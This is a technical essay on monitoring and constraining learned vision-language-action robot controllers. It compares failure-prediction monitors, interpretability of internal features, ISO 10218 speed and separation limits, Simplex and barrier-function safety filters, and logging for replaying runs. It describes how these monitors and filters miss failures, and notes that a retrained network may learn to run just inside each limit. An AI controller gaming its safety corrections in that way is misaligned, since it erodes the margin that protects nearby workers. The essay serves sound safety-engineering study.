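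The monitors performed poorly on a real robot. Huang and colleagues ran GR00T on a humanoid robot in two picking tasks, with 12 trials each, and then applied the monitors to the recordings. ActProbe's verdict was right in 6 trials of one task and 5 of the other, about the same as tossing a coin. SAFE-MLP was right in 5 of the 24 trials and STAC-Single in 1. The most likely cause is the alarm thresholds, which all came from simulated runs and evidently did not suit the real robot.

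### What a score of 0.74 gives an operator

Suppose the bracket cell fails in 20 of its 2,000 daily cycles (1%), and the monitor's scores for good and bad runs follow two bell curves of equal width. The engineer sets the threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of good runs. A monitor with an ROC-AUC of 0.738 would then raise about 99 false alarms a day and catch four or five of the 20 failures within the first five seconds of the cycle. SAFE-MLP, with an ROC-AUC of 0.648, would catch about three.

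An operator who answered every alarm would find nothing wrong about 95% of the time. With the threshold tightened to two false alarms a day, the monitor would catch only about two failures a week. A score this weak can't justify stopping the line, but it can help someone choose which recordings to review. The 100 or so runs that set off the alarm contain four or five failures, whereas 100 runs picked at random would contain one.

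Waiting longer makes the scores more accurate but less useful. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured this by finding the point of no return in simulated OpenVLA runs, where the estimated chance of success falls to 10% or less and stays there. They estimated that chance by restoring saved simulator states and letting the controller continue from each one repeatedly. Before the point of no return, their activation monitor had an ROC-AUC of 0.71, close to ActProbe's early score. The table shows the effect of raising the monitor's alarm threshold.

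| Threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught in time | Median time left when caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Even the strictest setting would produce about 280 false alarms a day in the bracket cell. This kind of test needs a simulator, because nobody can put a dropped bracket back exactly where it was a second earlier. But it is the right test for a warning, because an alarm that comes after the bracket has fallen behind the bin is too late to prevent the failure.

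### Studies that favour activations

The most dramatic result for activations is in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026). Mahato and Ren covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its successes from 57 in 100 runs to 17. Within the failed runs, a simple formula applied to one layer's activations separated the last 15 steps before a failure from earlier steps with an ROC-AUC of 0.972. A measure of disagreement between actions scored 0.496, no better than chance.

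Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the formula on runs that began from the same scenes, so this result may partly reflect the formula recognising those scenes. When the camera image shifted, the score fell to 0.689. The monitor also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run, even though its threshold was set on those same runs. At 2,000 cycles a day, that would be more than 6,600 warnings daily.

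The action measure was also narrow. It recorded how much OpenVLA's action changed when the researchers jittered the image slightly, not how much its actions changed over time. Mahato and Ren caution that their comparison does not show that activations contain anything unavailable from the camera image or other action signals.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing monitors of images, activations and actions on the same π0.5 runs. The paper's own monitor uses activations to estimate how much of the task remains and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind schedule. It learns only from successful demonstrations, which suits a factory with few failures to learn from. On new simulated tasks it scored 0.900 and SAFE-MLP scored 0.896. FIPER's action measure was close at 0.843, but its image measure scored 0.661 and STAC scored 0.482.

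On a real arm, the progress monitor scored 0.81 at picking out the moments after a failure in new tasks. SAFE-MLP, which reads the same activations, scored 0.60, and FIPER's action measure scored 0.59. Access to the activations was evidently not enough for a high score, and what the monitor had been trained to detect mattered more. However, the progress score rises automatically once a run takes longer than the average success, regardless of the activations, and Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare it with a plain timer.

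Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, found a wider gap in balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. On new tasks with OpenVLA, SAFE-MLP scored 0.775, STAC 0.624 and FIPER's action measure 0.604. But SAFE-MLP had learned from failed runs, unlike the two action measures. ActProbe's comparison with SAFE is fairer in this respect because both learn from the same labelled runs.

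Park and colleagues also improved on SAFE by changing how a monitor learns from activations. SAFE treats every step of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot worked well for most of it. Their method looks for the steps that best separate failed runs from successful ones, and reached 0.834. They did not train an action-only monitor in the same way, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from using activations rather than from the training method.

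An outsider with camera images may not need the activations. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses the current image and the proposed action chunk to predict a compressed description of the scene after the robot has acted, then scores that description for risk. The image is needed because a chunk that moves a bracket 20 mm to the left looks harmless unless the monitor also has the position of the fixture. On a measure that rewards both correct and early alarms, ReAP scored 0.701 with OpenVLA, compared with 0.622 for SAFE-MLP, and 0.780 with π0, compared with 0.758. With π0, ReAP's advantage came entirely from fewer false alarms. The published averages imply that it raised false alarms on about 4.5% of successful runs, compared with 10.6% for SAFE-MLP, but missed about 22% of failures, compared with 16%.

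### Predicting that a particular rule will break

An operator cannot tell from a general failure score which rule is at risk. To give a more specific warning, a monitor can join the measured part of a run to a forecast and score the combined run against an STL rule. It then subtracts from that score the allowance for prediction errors that Wan and colleagues describe.

If the forecast speed stays 9 mm/s below the 250 mm/s limit but the monitor allows 15 mm/s for forecast error, it raises an alarm even though the forecast complies. With an allowance of 5 mm/s, it would not. More accurate forecasts need a smaller allowance, so they lead to fewer needless alarms.

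The saved action chunk supplies most of the speed forecast. The eight steps the arm is about to execute cover the next 0.4 seconds, and the other eight are provisional. Forecasting force would require a predictor trained on recorded insertions, because force depends on how the bracket meets the fixture. Neither forecast needs activations, but an engineer could add them as an extra input and check whether the allowance shrinks, which would directly measure what they add for this rule.

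### Sparse autoencoders

Explaining a failure is harder, because someone has to work out what the activations mean. One layer of OpenVLA produces 4,096 activations for each image patch, word or action, and hardly any of them are zero. A network represents more concepts than a layer has activations, so each activation helps represent several concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of fixed patterns, called features:

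activations ≈ constant + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

Each u is a pattern of 4,096 numbers, and each α is its strength, which cannot be negative. Training adjusts the patterns to minimise

(reconstruction error)² + λ · (sum of the strengths)

The second term penalizes using many features at once, so most strengths are zero. For OpenVLA, a dictionary of 16,384 features might have about 50 active at a time. The sum misses roughly a fifth of the variation in the activations. The method also uses no labels, so a person or a program still has to work out what each feature means.

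Swann and colleagues applied this method to π0.5 and OpenVLA in 2026. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swann's team could interpret and steer many of the features, but that most were active only in a narrow set of runs or scenes. At most one in ten features was general, and on OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were. A feature that responds only to, say, one grey bin under one lamp is little help in explaining later failures.

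Ahmed and colleagues blame the method used by Swann's team, which averaged the activations for all the image patches, words and actions in a frame before looking for features. Their own system, MIND, analyses the activations for each patch, word and action separately, and they say that this yields many general features. Their results for OpenVLA are inconclusive. At most 59 of its 16,384 features, about one in 280, kept a valid name when the robot started from new positions. But other features may be general without matching any concept on the researchers' list, and π0.5 produced far more named features.

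### How MIND names and tests features

MIND starts with a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the state of the task, such as "bowl grasped", and others the next action, such as "gripper closing". MIND names a feature after a concept if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the feature is active at least 5% of the time when the concept is true. The name must then pass the same test on held-out runs.

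Naming a feature after a concept establishes only that the two occur together. Ahmed and colleagues test whether the feature affects the action by clamping it, which means holding it at one and a half times its highest recorded strength while the controller runs in simulation. For 12 of 14 movements on OpenVLA, clamping raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features or random patterns had almost no effect.

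In π0.5, a feature's name could correctly describe when it was active but mislead about the effect of changing it. One feature was named for movement in a particular direction and reliably accompanied that movement. Strengthening it by clamping pushed the arm the other way, reducing the share of steps in the named direction from 36% to 6%. An engineer who relied on the name to correct the controller would therefore have made its behaviour worse.

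MIND also uses the named features to detect failures. With π0.5 on four simulated tasks, it reached an ROC-AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that read the full activations. The difference is well within the margin of error, but MIND raised false alarms on 3% of successful runs, compared with 6% for the other monitor. Its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, which is prompt but too late to be an early warning.

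With another VLA, LingBot-VLA, MIND scored 0.58 on a two-armed pot-lifting task and the full activations scored 0.60, both close to chance. Most of these failures happened after the opening frames that the researchers scored, so there may have been little to detect. On a bell-pressing task, where every failed arm stopped short of the bell, MIND scored 0.72 and the full activations 0.63. Neither comparison includes a monitor that reads only actions, so MIND's results can't show whether looking inside the model detects failures better than watching its actions.

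Ahmed and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a physical arm, where it failed in 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot and its lid on a stove and in 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. MIND's main monitor scored 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups, with margins of error that include chance. The operator had stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so the recordings contained little of each failure. The best of several alternative monitors, all designed beforehand, scored 0.84 on the stove task and caught 8 of the 11 failures with one false alarm. The 0.84 is somewhat inflated because this monitor was chosen after the results were known.

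### Misjudged position or early decision?

Suppose a robot reaches for a bowl and its gripper closes short of it. The controller may have estimated the bowl's position wrongly, or it may have begun to close the gripper too early. Both mistakes look the same on video, and Ahmed and colleagues use this case to show what activations might add.

MIND reports an early decision if the feature for "gripper about to close" is active and the feature for "gripper near the bowl" is not. If both were active while the gripper was still short of the bowl, that would suggest a misjudged position. No measurement of the arm could distinguish these two cases in a single run.

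However, the reasoning depends heavily on a feature being inactive. Under the naming rule, a feature can be inactive for up to 95% of the moments when its concept is true. One inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the network did not register the bowl as near, although several inactive features with the same name would be stronger evidence. The other half of the evidence, the command to close the gripper, is already in the saved action chunk.

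An engineer can also investigate from outside by moving the bowl between trials. If the gripper closes 30 mm short of the bowl wherever the bowl is, the controller is probably following the bowl with a wrong estimate of its position. If the gripper closes at the same point in space each time, the bowl's position does not control when it closes. This method takes many runs, and it shows how the controller tends to behave rather than what caused one recorded failure.

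MIND's explanations are not yet reliable enough to replace such experiments. A language model turns the record of active features into a short diagnosis. Checked against the simulator's account, the diagnosis named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, while a mechanical rule applied to the same record was right in 16. On the physical arm, the language model was right in 3 of 8 stove failures, often confusing a lid the robot never grasped with one it failed to place. On the cup task, it was right in 4 of 10 failures and described only one or two of the eight successful attempts as normal.

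Some of what researchers find inside the network is also visible from outside. Rogers and colleagues looked for features linked to failure in OpenVLA, and of the 30 runs in which the clearest one was strongest, 29 failed. Videos showed that this feature was active while the robot hovered almost motionless near its target. Joint speeds would also show this hovering. So far the feature only indicates when the robot is hovering, though it might still be useful if researchers could use it to explain why.

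### Cheap signals and the task itself

Wan and colleagues argue in their survey of robot checks that the easier a verdict is to obtain, the less information it gives about the task. Human judgment is closest to what the task requires, but it is slow and expensive. Signals that the controller already produces are available at every step with almost no extra effort, but they describe the controller and relate only indirectly to the task. The survey puts both SAFE and Sentinel in this last group.

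In one of the real-arm tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the robot had to pour coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any, and beans can spill even when the robot's actions look normal. When this task was new to the monitors, STAC scored 0.34 and SAFE-MLP 0.31, both worse than chance. The progress monitor scored 0.84, but only 0.26 when its training included the task. With 20 runs per task, these differences may be largely noise, and none of the scores would justify relying on a monitor to detect a spill.

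The survey's grouping is less convincing for monitors that learn from labelled outcomes. SAFE reads only activations and ActProbe mainly actions, but both were trained on runs that people or simulators had labelled as successes or failures. Their scores therefore relate to task success as long as the labels are right and new runs resemble the old ones. If the labels count an upside-down bracket as a success, neither monitor is trained to raise an alarm when the arm smoothly inserts one.

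A cheap signal can also be direct. The load cell in Neuromeka's factory gives an immediate reading that depends on whether the cable has gone in, and it costs almost nothing per insertion. But it checks only one kind of part in one fixture, and somebody had to know in advance what to measure.

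## Limiting motion without reading the model

A runtime monitor warns somebody that a run may be failing, but the safety controller in the bracket cell acts by itself. It slows the arm if the arm exceeds 250 mm/s while an operator is near, regardless of why the VLA commanded that speed. The controller contains no neural network, so engineers can verify it like any other machine control, by reviewing its program, testing each limit and calculating how often its parts fail.

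*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this design as a separation of capability from authority. The learned controller proposes movements, and a second layer determines whether they reach the motors. If the design works, the owner doesn't need to interpret the network's weights or wait 740 years for a clean record. But somebody still has to express each danger as a limit on something a sensor can measure.

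### Speed, position and force limits

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build robots into working cells. The 2025 edition of Part 2 (ISO, 2025) absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people. It also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can validate only a whole application, including its tool, parts and program, as collaborative.

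Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compare the old and new editions. Several of the safety functions they list would work the same way with a learned controller as with a taught program:

- Speed monitoring checks the arm's speed against a limit. "Reduced speed" means at most 250 mm/s, and integrators can set other limits for other phases of the work.
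- Software limits keep the arm out of chosen regions, like invisible walls. Dynamic limits can change during work, for example when an operator enters one half of the cell.
- Stopping-time and stopping-distance limits keep the arm slow enough to stop within a set time or distance.
- Monitored standstill lets a stationary arm keep its motor power as long as it does not move.
- A protective stop halts the arm when a safety function detects a violation or a person comes too close. An emergency stop, by contrast, requires someone to press a button.

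The required reliability depends partly on the robot. An arm that weighs at most 10 kg and cannot exceed 50 N or 250 mm/s is in Class I, and its safety functions need only performance level b. Any heavier, stronger or faster arm is in Class II, and its safety functions need level d. The bracket arm presses with up to 60 N, so it is in Class II.

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people, but not hard enough to hurt them. ISO distinguishes a transient contact, in which the person can recoil, from a quasi-static one, in which the arm traps part of the body against something. It lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a force limit becomes a speed limit. Treat the body region as a spring of stiffness k that can take a force F, and let m_r and m_h be the effective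 masses of the robot and the body region. The highest safe speed is then

v = F / √(k · m), where m = m_r · m_h / (m_r + m_h)

Suppose F is 100 N, k is 50,000 N/m, and the masses are 9 kg and 1 kg. Then m is 0.9 kg and the speed limit is 0.47 m/s. The formula does not depend on the program that moves the arm. It also does not account for the sharpness of the tool, so the pressure limits matter too. Hartmann and colleagues report that integrators must now measure contact forces and pressures on the finished cell.

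### The separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring is meant to prevent all contact. The arm must stop before a person can reach it, so the layer must account for how far both can travel in the meantime. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which is now a binding annex of ISO 10218-2. The table applies the formula to a person walking at 1.6 m/s and an arm moving at 1.0 m/s that reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in 0.3 seconds.

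| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the arm has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| Arm's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Arm's movement while it brakes | stopping distance | 0.15 m |
| Reach into the sensing field before detection, plus errors in both positions | allowances | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.09 m |

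More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, so delays add a lot to it. If the sensor takes another 0.1 seconds to respond, the person covers another 0.16 m and the arm another 0.10 m, and the distance grows to 1.35 m. With the same braking, an arm moving at 250 mm/s needs only 0.51 m.

The specification also allows a system to recalculate continuously, which turns the measured distance d into a speed limit. In the version that Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use as a baseline, the limit is

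v = √( v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C) ) − aT − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a the arm's braking rate, T the reaction time and C the allowances. With the example's braking rate of 3.33 m/s², the formula gives 1.0 m/s at 1.09 m and 0.52 m/s at 0.7 m. Many cells use a simpler method. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors two fields on the floor. The arm slows down as a person crosses the outer field and stops when the person enters the inner one.

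The calculation holds only for people who move no faster than it assumes. Someone who lunges at 2.5 m/s covers a metre in 0.4 seconds, while the arm covers 0.25 m, so they meet before the arm has stopped. Even when it holds, the calculation guarantees only that the arm will have stopped, so a person can still walk into it.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture is more flexible than speed limits and stops because it keeps a second controller ready to take over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a monitor that detects an imminent violation, a backup controller that continuously computes a safe command, and a switch that chooses which controller's command goes to the machine. The backup doesn't need to do the job well, and for a robot arm it may only need to brake.

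The switch has to act before anything goes wrong. Suppose the arm moves at 1.0 m/s towards a wall 0.20 m away, and the switch checks every 0.1 seconds. The arm needs 0.15 m to stop, so it could still stop now. If the switch lets the VLA continue until the next check, only 0.10 m will remain, so it must hand over to the backup now. Simplex proves that the backup can still keep the machine safe after every step the switch allows.

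To establish this, some engineers thoroughly verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switch in advance. Others accept an unverified backup and check its plan during operation, so that the machine can always fall back on the last plan that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that the second approach is safe without using any internal information about either controller. In one case study, neural networks flying groups of simulated F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

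In the traditional design, once the backup took over, it stayed in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the learned controller, which a factory needs in order to resume normal production after the backup intervenes.

Braking is easy to verify as a fallback, but it isn't always safe. If the arm has trapped an operator's hand against the fixture, braking keeps the hand trapped. Whoever chooses the fallback has to foresee such cases.

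### Barrier functions and reachability checks

A control barrier function leaves the learned controller in charge and changes its command as little as possible. Engineers choose a function h of the arm's state that is positive where the arm is safe and zero at the edge of danger, such as the distance to an obstacle. Every command must then satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

With α at 2 per second, an arm 100 mm from the fixture wall may approach at no more than 200 mm/s, and an arm 10 mm away at no more than 20 mm/s. If the VLA commands 250 mm/s at 100 mm, the filter replaces that command with the nearest one that satisfies the rule, which either slows the arm or turns it aside. As long as every command satisfies the rule, h never falls below zero.

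A reachability check works on one planned movement at a time. It calculates every position the arm could occupy during the movement and the braking after it, and every position a person could reach in the same period. If the two regions do not overlap, the movement may go ahead. Otherwise the arm follows the last braking plan that passed. Wan and colleagues note that a reachability check covers only the trajectory in question, while a barrier certificate holds for all possible trajectories.

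| Method | What it proves | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Separation monitoring | The arm stops before a person reaches it | The sensor detects the person in time, the person is no faster than assumed, and the brakes perform as measured |
| Simplex | A safe fallback remains available after every step | The model of the machine is accurate, and the switch acts before the last moment |
| Barrier function | An arm that starts in the safe region stays there | The arm follows its commands closely, the map includes every obstacle, and a permitted command always exists |
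| Reachability check | No collision can occur during this movement or the stop after it | Tracking and sensing errors stay within known bounds, as do people's speed and acceleration |

No row of the table refers to the learned controller, so these methods work with a network that nobody can read. But each proof is about a model of the arm and its surroundings, which the real cell may not match. Parma and colleagues built the ISO separation rules into a barrier function and write that it "mathematically guarantees safety". Yet their recording from a real arm shows moments when the arm was still moving towards a person who was already too close. The person had approached too quickly and the motors could not reverse the arm at once, so no permitted command, in the table's sense, existed. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger allowance, which would make such moments rarer.

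### What a safety filter did to a VLA

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added a barrier-function filter to an unmodified π0.5 model. The filter builds a map of free space and computes a function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive elsewhere. It then applies the barrier rule to hundreds of points on the arm and on whatever the gripper holds. They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with added obstacles, with 1,600 runs per method. The older filter in the table, VLSA, protects only the end of the arm.

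| Setting | Runs without a collision | Successful runs | Successful and collision-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| All tasks, new filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| All tasks, new filter ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| All tasks, older filter | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Varied target objects, π0.5 alone | 26.8% | 49.5% | 20.8% |
| Varied target objects, new filter | 94.2% | 39.0% | 38.2% |

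Overall, the filter improved safety and success, because collisions had been ruining many runs. But on the tasks with varied target objects, success fell by more than ten percentage points. In some of the failures, the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the VLA then reached for an object that the filter would not let it touch. With the older filter, the robot completed more tasks but collided in three times as many runs, even though the researchers had specified the obstacle for that filter.

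Nearly 9% of runs with the new filter still had a collision, although a filter that covers the whole arm should in principle allow none. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons. The sensors never observed some obstacles, held objects slipped in the gripper after the filter had fixed their outline, and contact with the simulator's simplified shapes sometimes threw the arm off its commanded speed. Each of these violated an assumption of the proof. They also demonstrated the filter on a real arm while a person interfered with the task, but they don't report a failure rate.

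How a filter intervenes matters more with a learned controller than with a taught path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* that a filter which pushes the arm aside takes it to places that never appeared in the demonstrations, where the network makes more mistakes. Their filter, PACS, uses reachability checks and only slows or stops the arm along the path the network generated.

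On a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, PACS succeeded in 80% of 30 runs, compared with 43% for a barrier-function filter and 77% for the unfiltered controller. Across four combinations of task and controller, average success was 79% without PACS and 80% with it. Every unfiltered run broke a safety constraint at some point, and no filtered run did. Any moment when a harmful collision was possible counted as a violation, even if the arm hit no one.

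The results were worse in simulation. Average success fell from 91% with the usual motion software to 69% with PACS set to avoid all contact. With the PACS software running but its stops switched off, average success was 70%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from converting the network's actions into a form that the filter could check, and an owner would see that loss even if the filter never intervened.

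### When the filter is itself learned

Geometry can describe a collision but describes a spill poorly. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) proposes learning the filter as well. Engineers train a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed "latent" description of the camera images will change. A classifier marks which latent states count as failures, and the reachability analysis uses the world model's predictions.

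This extends protection to dangers that nobody can write as a formula, but it gives up the main advantage of a separate layer. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which a world model with gaps in its training data predicted that a robot about to fail would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions can let through even failures it has learned to recognise.

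Later work reduces the problem but does not remove it. *When World Models Lie* (2026) measures the world model's recent prediction errors and makes the filter more cautious as they grow. Its guarantee covers how often the error allowance is large enough, not whether the robot avoids failure. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), learned filters lowered collision rates, but on two tasks the rates stayed high when the filter used camera images rather than exact positions.

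*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter tuned to accept almost no failures will also refuse safe actions when its latent description doesn't distinguish them from unsafe ones. The paper also warns that a certificate in the latent space does not automatically certify the real system. A factory that installs a learned filter therefore has two opaque networks to audit, and the filter needs the same kind of statistical evidence as the controller. The filter may still be worth having as an extra layer on top of conventional limits.

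### Harms inside the limits

If engineers have verified the limits on an arm's motion, nobody needs to read the model to rule out the injuries those limits prevent. But the arm can still cause other harm while obeying all of them.

A half-kilogram bracket that falls one metre lands with about 4.9 joules of energy, however slowly the arm was carrying it. For a task where the robot took blocks from a person's hand, Römer and colleagues limited impacts to 0.265 joules on a free hand and 0.014 joules on a trapped one. For a fork near the eye, the limit was 0.001 joules. If the moving part of the bracket arm has an effective mass of 4 kg, it carries 0.125 joules at its speed limit of 250 mm/s. By those figures, it could strike a free hand safely but would exceed the limit for a trapped hand almost ninefold. The safe energy also depends on whether the edge is sharp or blunt, so changing the tool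 can make the same speed limit unsafe.

Defenders reply that ISO 10218 covers more than motion. ISO's introduction contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues, and the standard has separate requirements for grippers and tools. Integrators can round off edges, fit a gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails and put a guard under the arm's path. A learned controller also commands the gripper, so integrators should go further, for example by adding a conventional interlock that blocks the "open" command unless the bracket is in the fixture or over a tray.

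Defective welds are harder to prevent by limiting the arm's motion. A welding robot can follow the right path at the right speed and still leave a joint that breaks months later and injures someone far from the factory. Inspecting the weld might catch such a defect, and it doesn't require reading the model either.

Motion limits therefore achieve less than the argument implies, but the gaps don't by themselves justify reading the model. Most of them require another interlock or an inspection of the product. Access to the network would help most with dangers nobody has foreseen, but the methods for interpreting activations are still too unreliable to depend on for this.

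### Missed people and relaxed limits

A separation monitor protects only the people it detects. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods…*, compared four ways of locating a person with a depth camera and neural networks. One of them did not detect the person in certain poses. Arms were often misplaced, and beyond 5 m from the camera the position error could exceed half a metre. The allowances in the worked example total 0.2 m, which is too little to cover an error that large. With a half-metre error, a person who appears to be 1.09 m away may be only 0.59 m away.

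The usual answer is a simpler sensor. A laser scanner stops the arm for anything that enters its field, so it can't fail to recognise a person, but it also stops the arm for a delivery cart. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell people from vehicles so that the arm can keep working when a vehicle passes. Bricher and Müller report that their networks cut the time per job by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner in a trial with one person and one task, but they stress that their system is not certified. The more a factory relies on recognition to avoid needless stops, the more its safety again depends on a learned model, now in the sensor. Reading the VLA's weights would not help to check that model, because the safety layer has its own sensors.

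Needless stops also give staff a reason to weaken the limits. Parma and colleagues simulated about four hours of work beside a moving person. The arm completed 41 laps of its task with standard separation monitoring and 789 with their preferred barrier-function controller, which predicts the person's movement. The person's movements were recorded and did not respond to the robot, so the gap may be smaller in a real cell, but a supervisor who loses even a third of the day's output will look for the cause.

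The easiest way to relax a limit is to edit a number. If someone lowers the assumed walking speed from 1.6 to 0.8 m/s, the separation distance in the example falls from 1.09 to 0.77 m, and the safety controller reliably enforces the wrong distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), for example, assumes 0.8 m/s, citing its small workspace. That may be reasonable for hands at a table, but not for someone walking in from the aisle.

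ISO 10218:2025 has some defences against this. Hartmann and colleagues report that safety settings must now carry checksums, short codes that change whenever a setting does, and be protected against unauthorised changes. An annex gives advice on how to stop people from bypassing safeguards at loading stations. These measures make tampering visible, but removing the motive for it requires fewer needless stops. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* describes one way to reduce them, by recording where operators actually stand, proposing new zones from the recordings and comparing the effect on cycle time and floor space. An engineer still has to check the new zones against the separation formula, because operators may later stand in places where the recordings show nobody.

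### Interventions as evidence

Each time the safety layer slows, stops or redirects the arm, the learned controller's command has conflicted with a safety limit. Injuries are too rare for an auditor to learn much about a controller from them, but these conflicts may happen every day. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* reports the intervention rate alongside success and collisions. With a barrier-function filter, an auditor can also measure the size of each correction, which is the difference between the command the filter received and the one it passed on. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* adds up the time the arm spent closer to a person than the separation distance allows.

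Suppose the VLA in the bracket cell commands more than 250 mm/s near an operator 50 times a day, and the safety controller corrects it each time, so nobody is hurt. If the speed limiter developed a hidden fault, the arm would exceed the limit within about a quarter of an hour. If the VLA instead needed correcting once a year and the limiter was tested monthly, the chance of a dangerous command before a test found the fault would be only about one in 24. The VLA's behaviour therefore still matters when the limits are verified, and the intervention rate measures it without anyone reading the network.

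When counting interventions, an auditor should separate stops caused by a person's movement from corrections to the VLA's commands, because a protective stop may mean only that someone walked up to a well-behaved arm. The auditor should also divide the total by the hours that people spent near the arm, since a low count may only mean that the operator was away. A sudden fall in interventions may mean that the VLA's behaviour has improved, but it may also mean that a sensor has failed or that somebody has widened a limit, which would change the settings checksum.

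Engineers can also train on these records. Phan and colleagues use the fallback's interventions to retrain the neural controller during operation, and Wan and colleagues describe robots that learn from moments when a human operator took over. Retraining should reduce interventions, but it also produces a new version of the controller with no record of safe operation. A network that has learned to avoid corrections may also operate just inside each limit. The auditor should therefore compare how often the arm crosses its limits and how close it comes to them before and after retraining.

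## What a log must hold to reconstruct a run

Suppose the bracket arm strikes an operator's hand. An investigator will ask how fast the arm was moving, what the VLA commanded and what would have prevented the collision. A log may have enough data to answer one of these questions but be useless for the others.

| Purpose | Question about the blow | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Show what happened | Was the arm moving faster than 250 mm/s? | Time-stamped measurements of the arm, the part and any people nearby |
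| Reproduce the model's output | Does the same network give the same action chunk again? | Everything that went into the computation |
| Find the cause | What change would have kept the arm away from the hand? | All of the above, a way to change one input at a time, and facts from outside the robot |

A log can show what happened without data from inside the network, so a log that is good enough for a taught robot would also work here. Reproducing the controller's output doesn't require a force sensor, but even a perfect replay of that output can't show whether the arm hit anything.

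Replay is most useful when an investigator changes the inputs. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses it to test whether a VLA's written instruction affects its actions. At every decision, the test holds the images, the robot's state and the starting noise fixed, changes the instruction and computes a new action, which the robot does not execute. If the bracket VLA produces nearly the same chunk under a quite different instruction, the wording probably did not send the arm towards the hand. This method will never reveal some causes, such as a supervisor having halved the assumed walking speed in the safety settings last month, because no camera image records that change.

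### What a replay of the model needs

A controller that samples its actions can still be replayed exactly, at least on paper. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Retriever*, software for running robot programs whose parts work at different speeds, write the action as

a = f(z, ε)

where z is the input and ε the random draw, so the log needs both. The idea is older than learned robots. *AUDITA* (2026) traces it to CSAR, an earlier accountability system that logged a program's inputs and random choices. For the bracket cell, the list is longer than two symbols suggest.

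| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact inputs | A compressed or neighbouring video frame is a different input |
| Instruction text | A small change of wording may change the chunk |
| Model version and hash | A hash is a short code computed from a file, so it exposes last month's weights under this month's name |
| Starting noise, or the seed | The noise may decide whether the arm grips from the left or the right |
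| Software and hardware configuration | The number of flow-matching steps, the number format and the processor all affect the arithmetic |
| Synchronised clocks | Without them, nobody can put images, commands and people in order |
| Interventions by filters and people | They explain why the arm did something other than what the chunk commanded |

"Exact inputs" means the particular images the network used, after cropping and resizing, plus any memory it carried over from earlier decisions. Each camera delivers 30 images a second and the VLA takes one from each every 0.4 seconds, so an investigator can't tell from a video file alone which images it took. At 250 mm/s, the arm moves about 8 mm between consecutive images. Zhao and colleagues therefore log an identifier for every input a module used, and when each result became available to the rest of the system.

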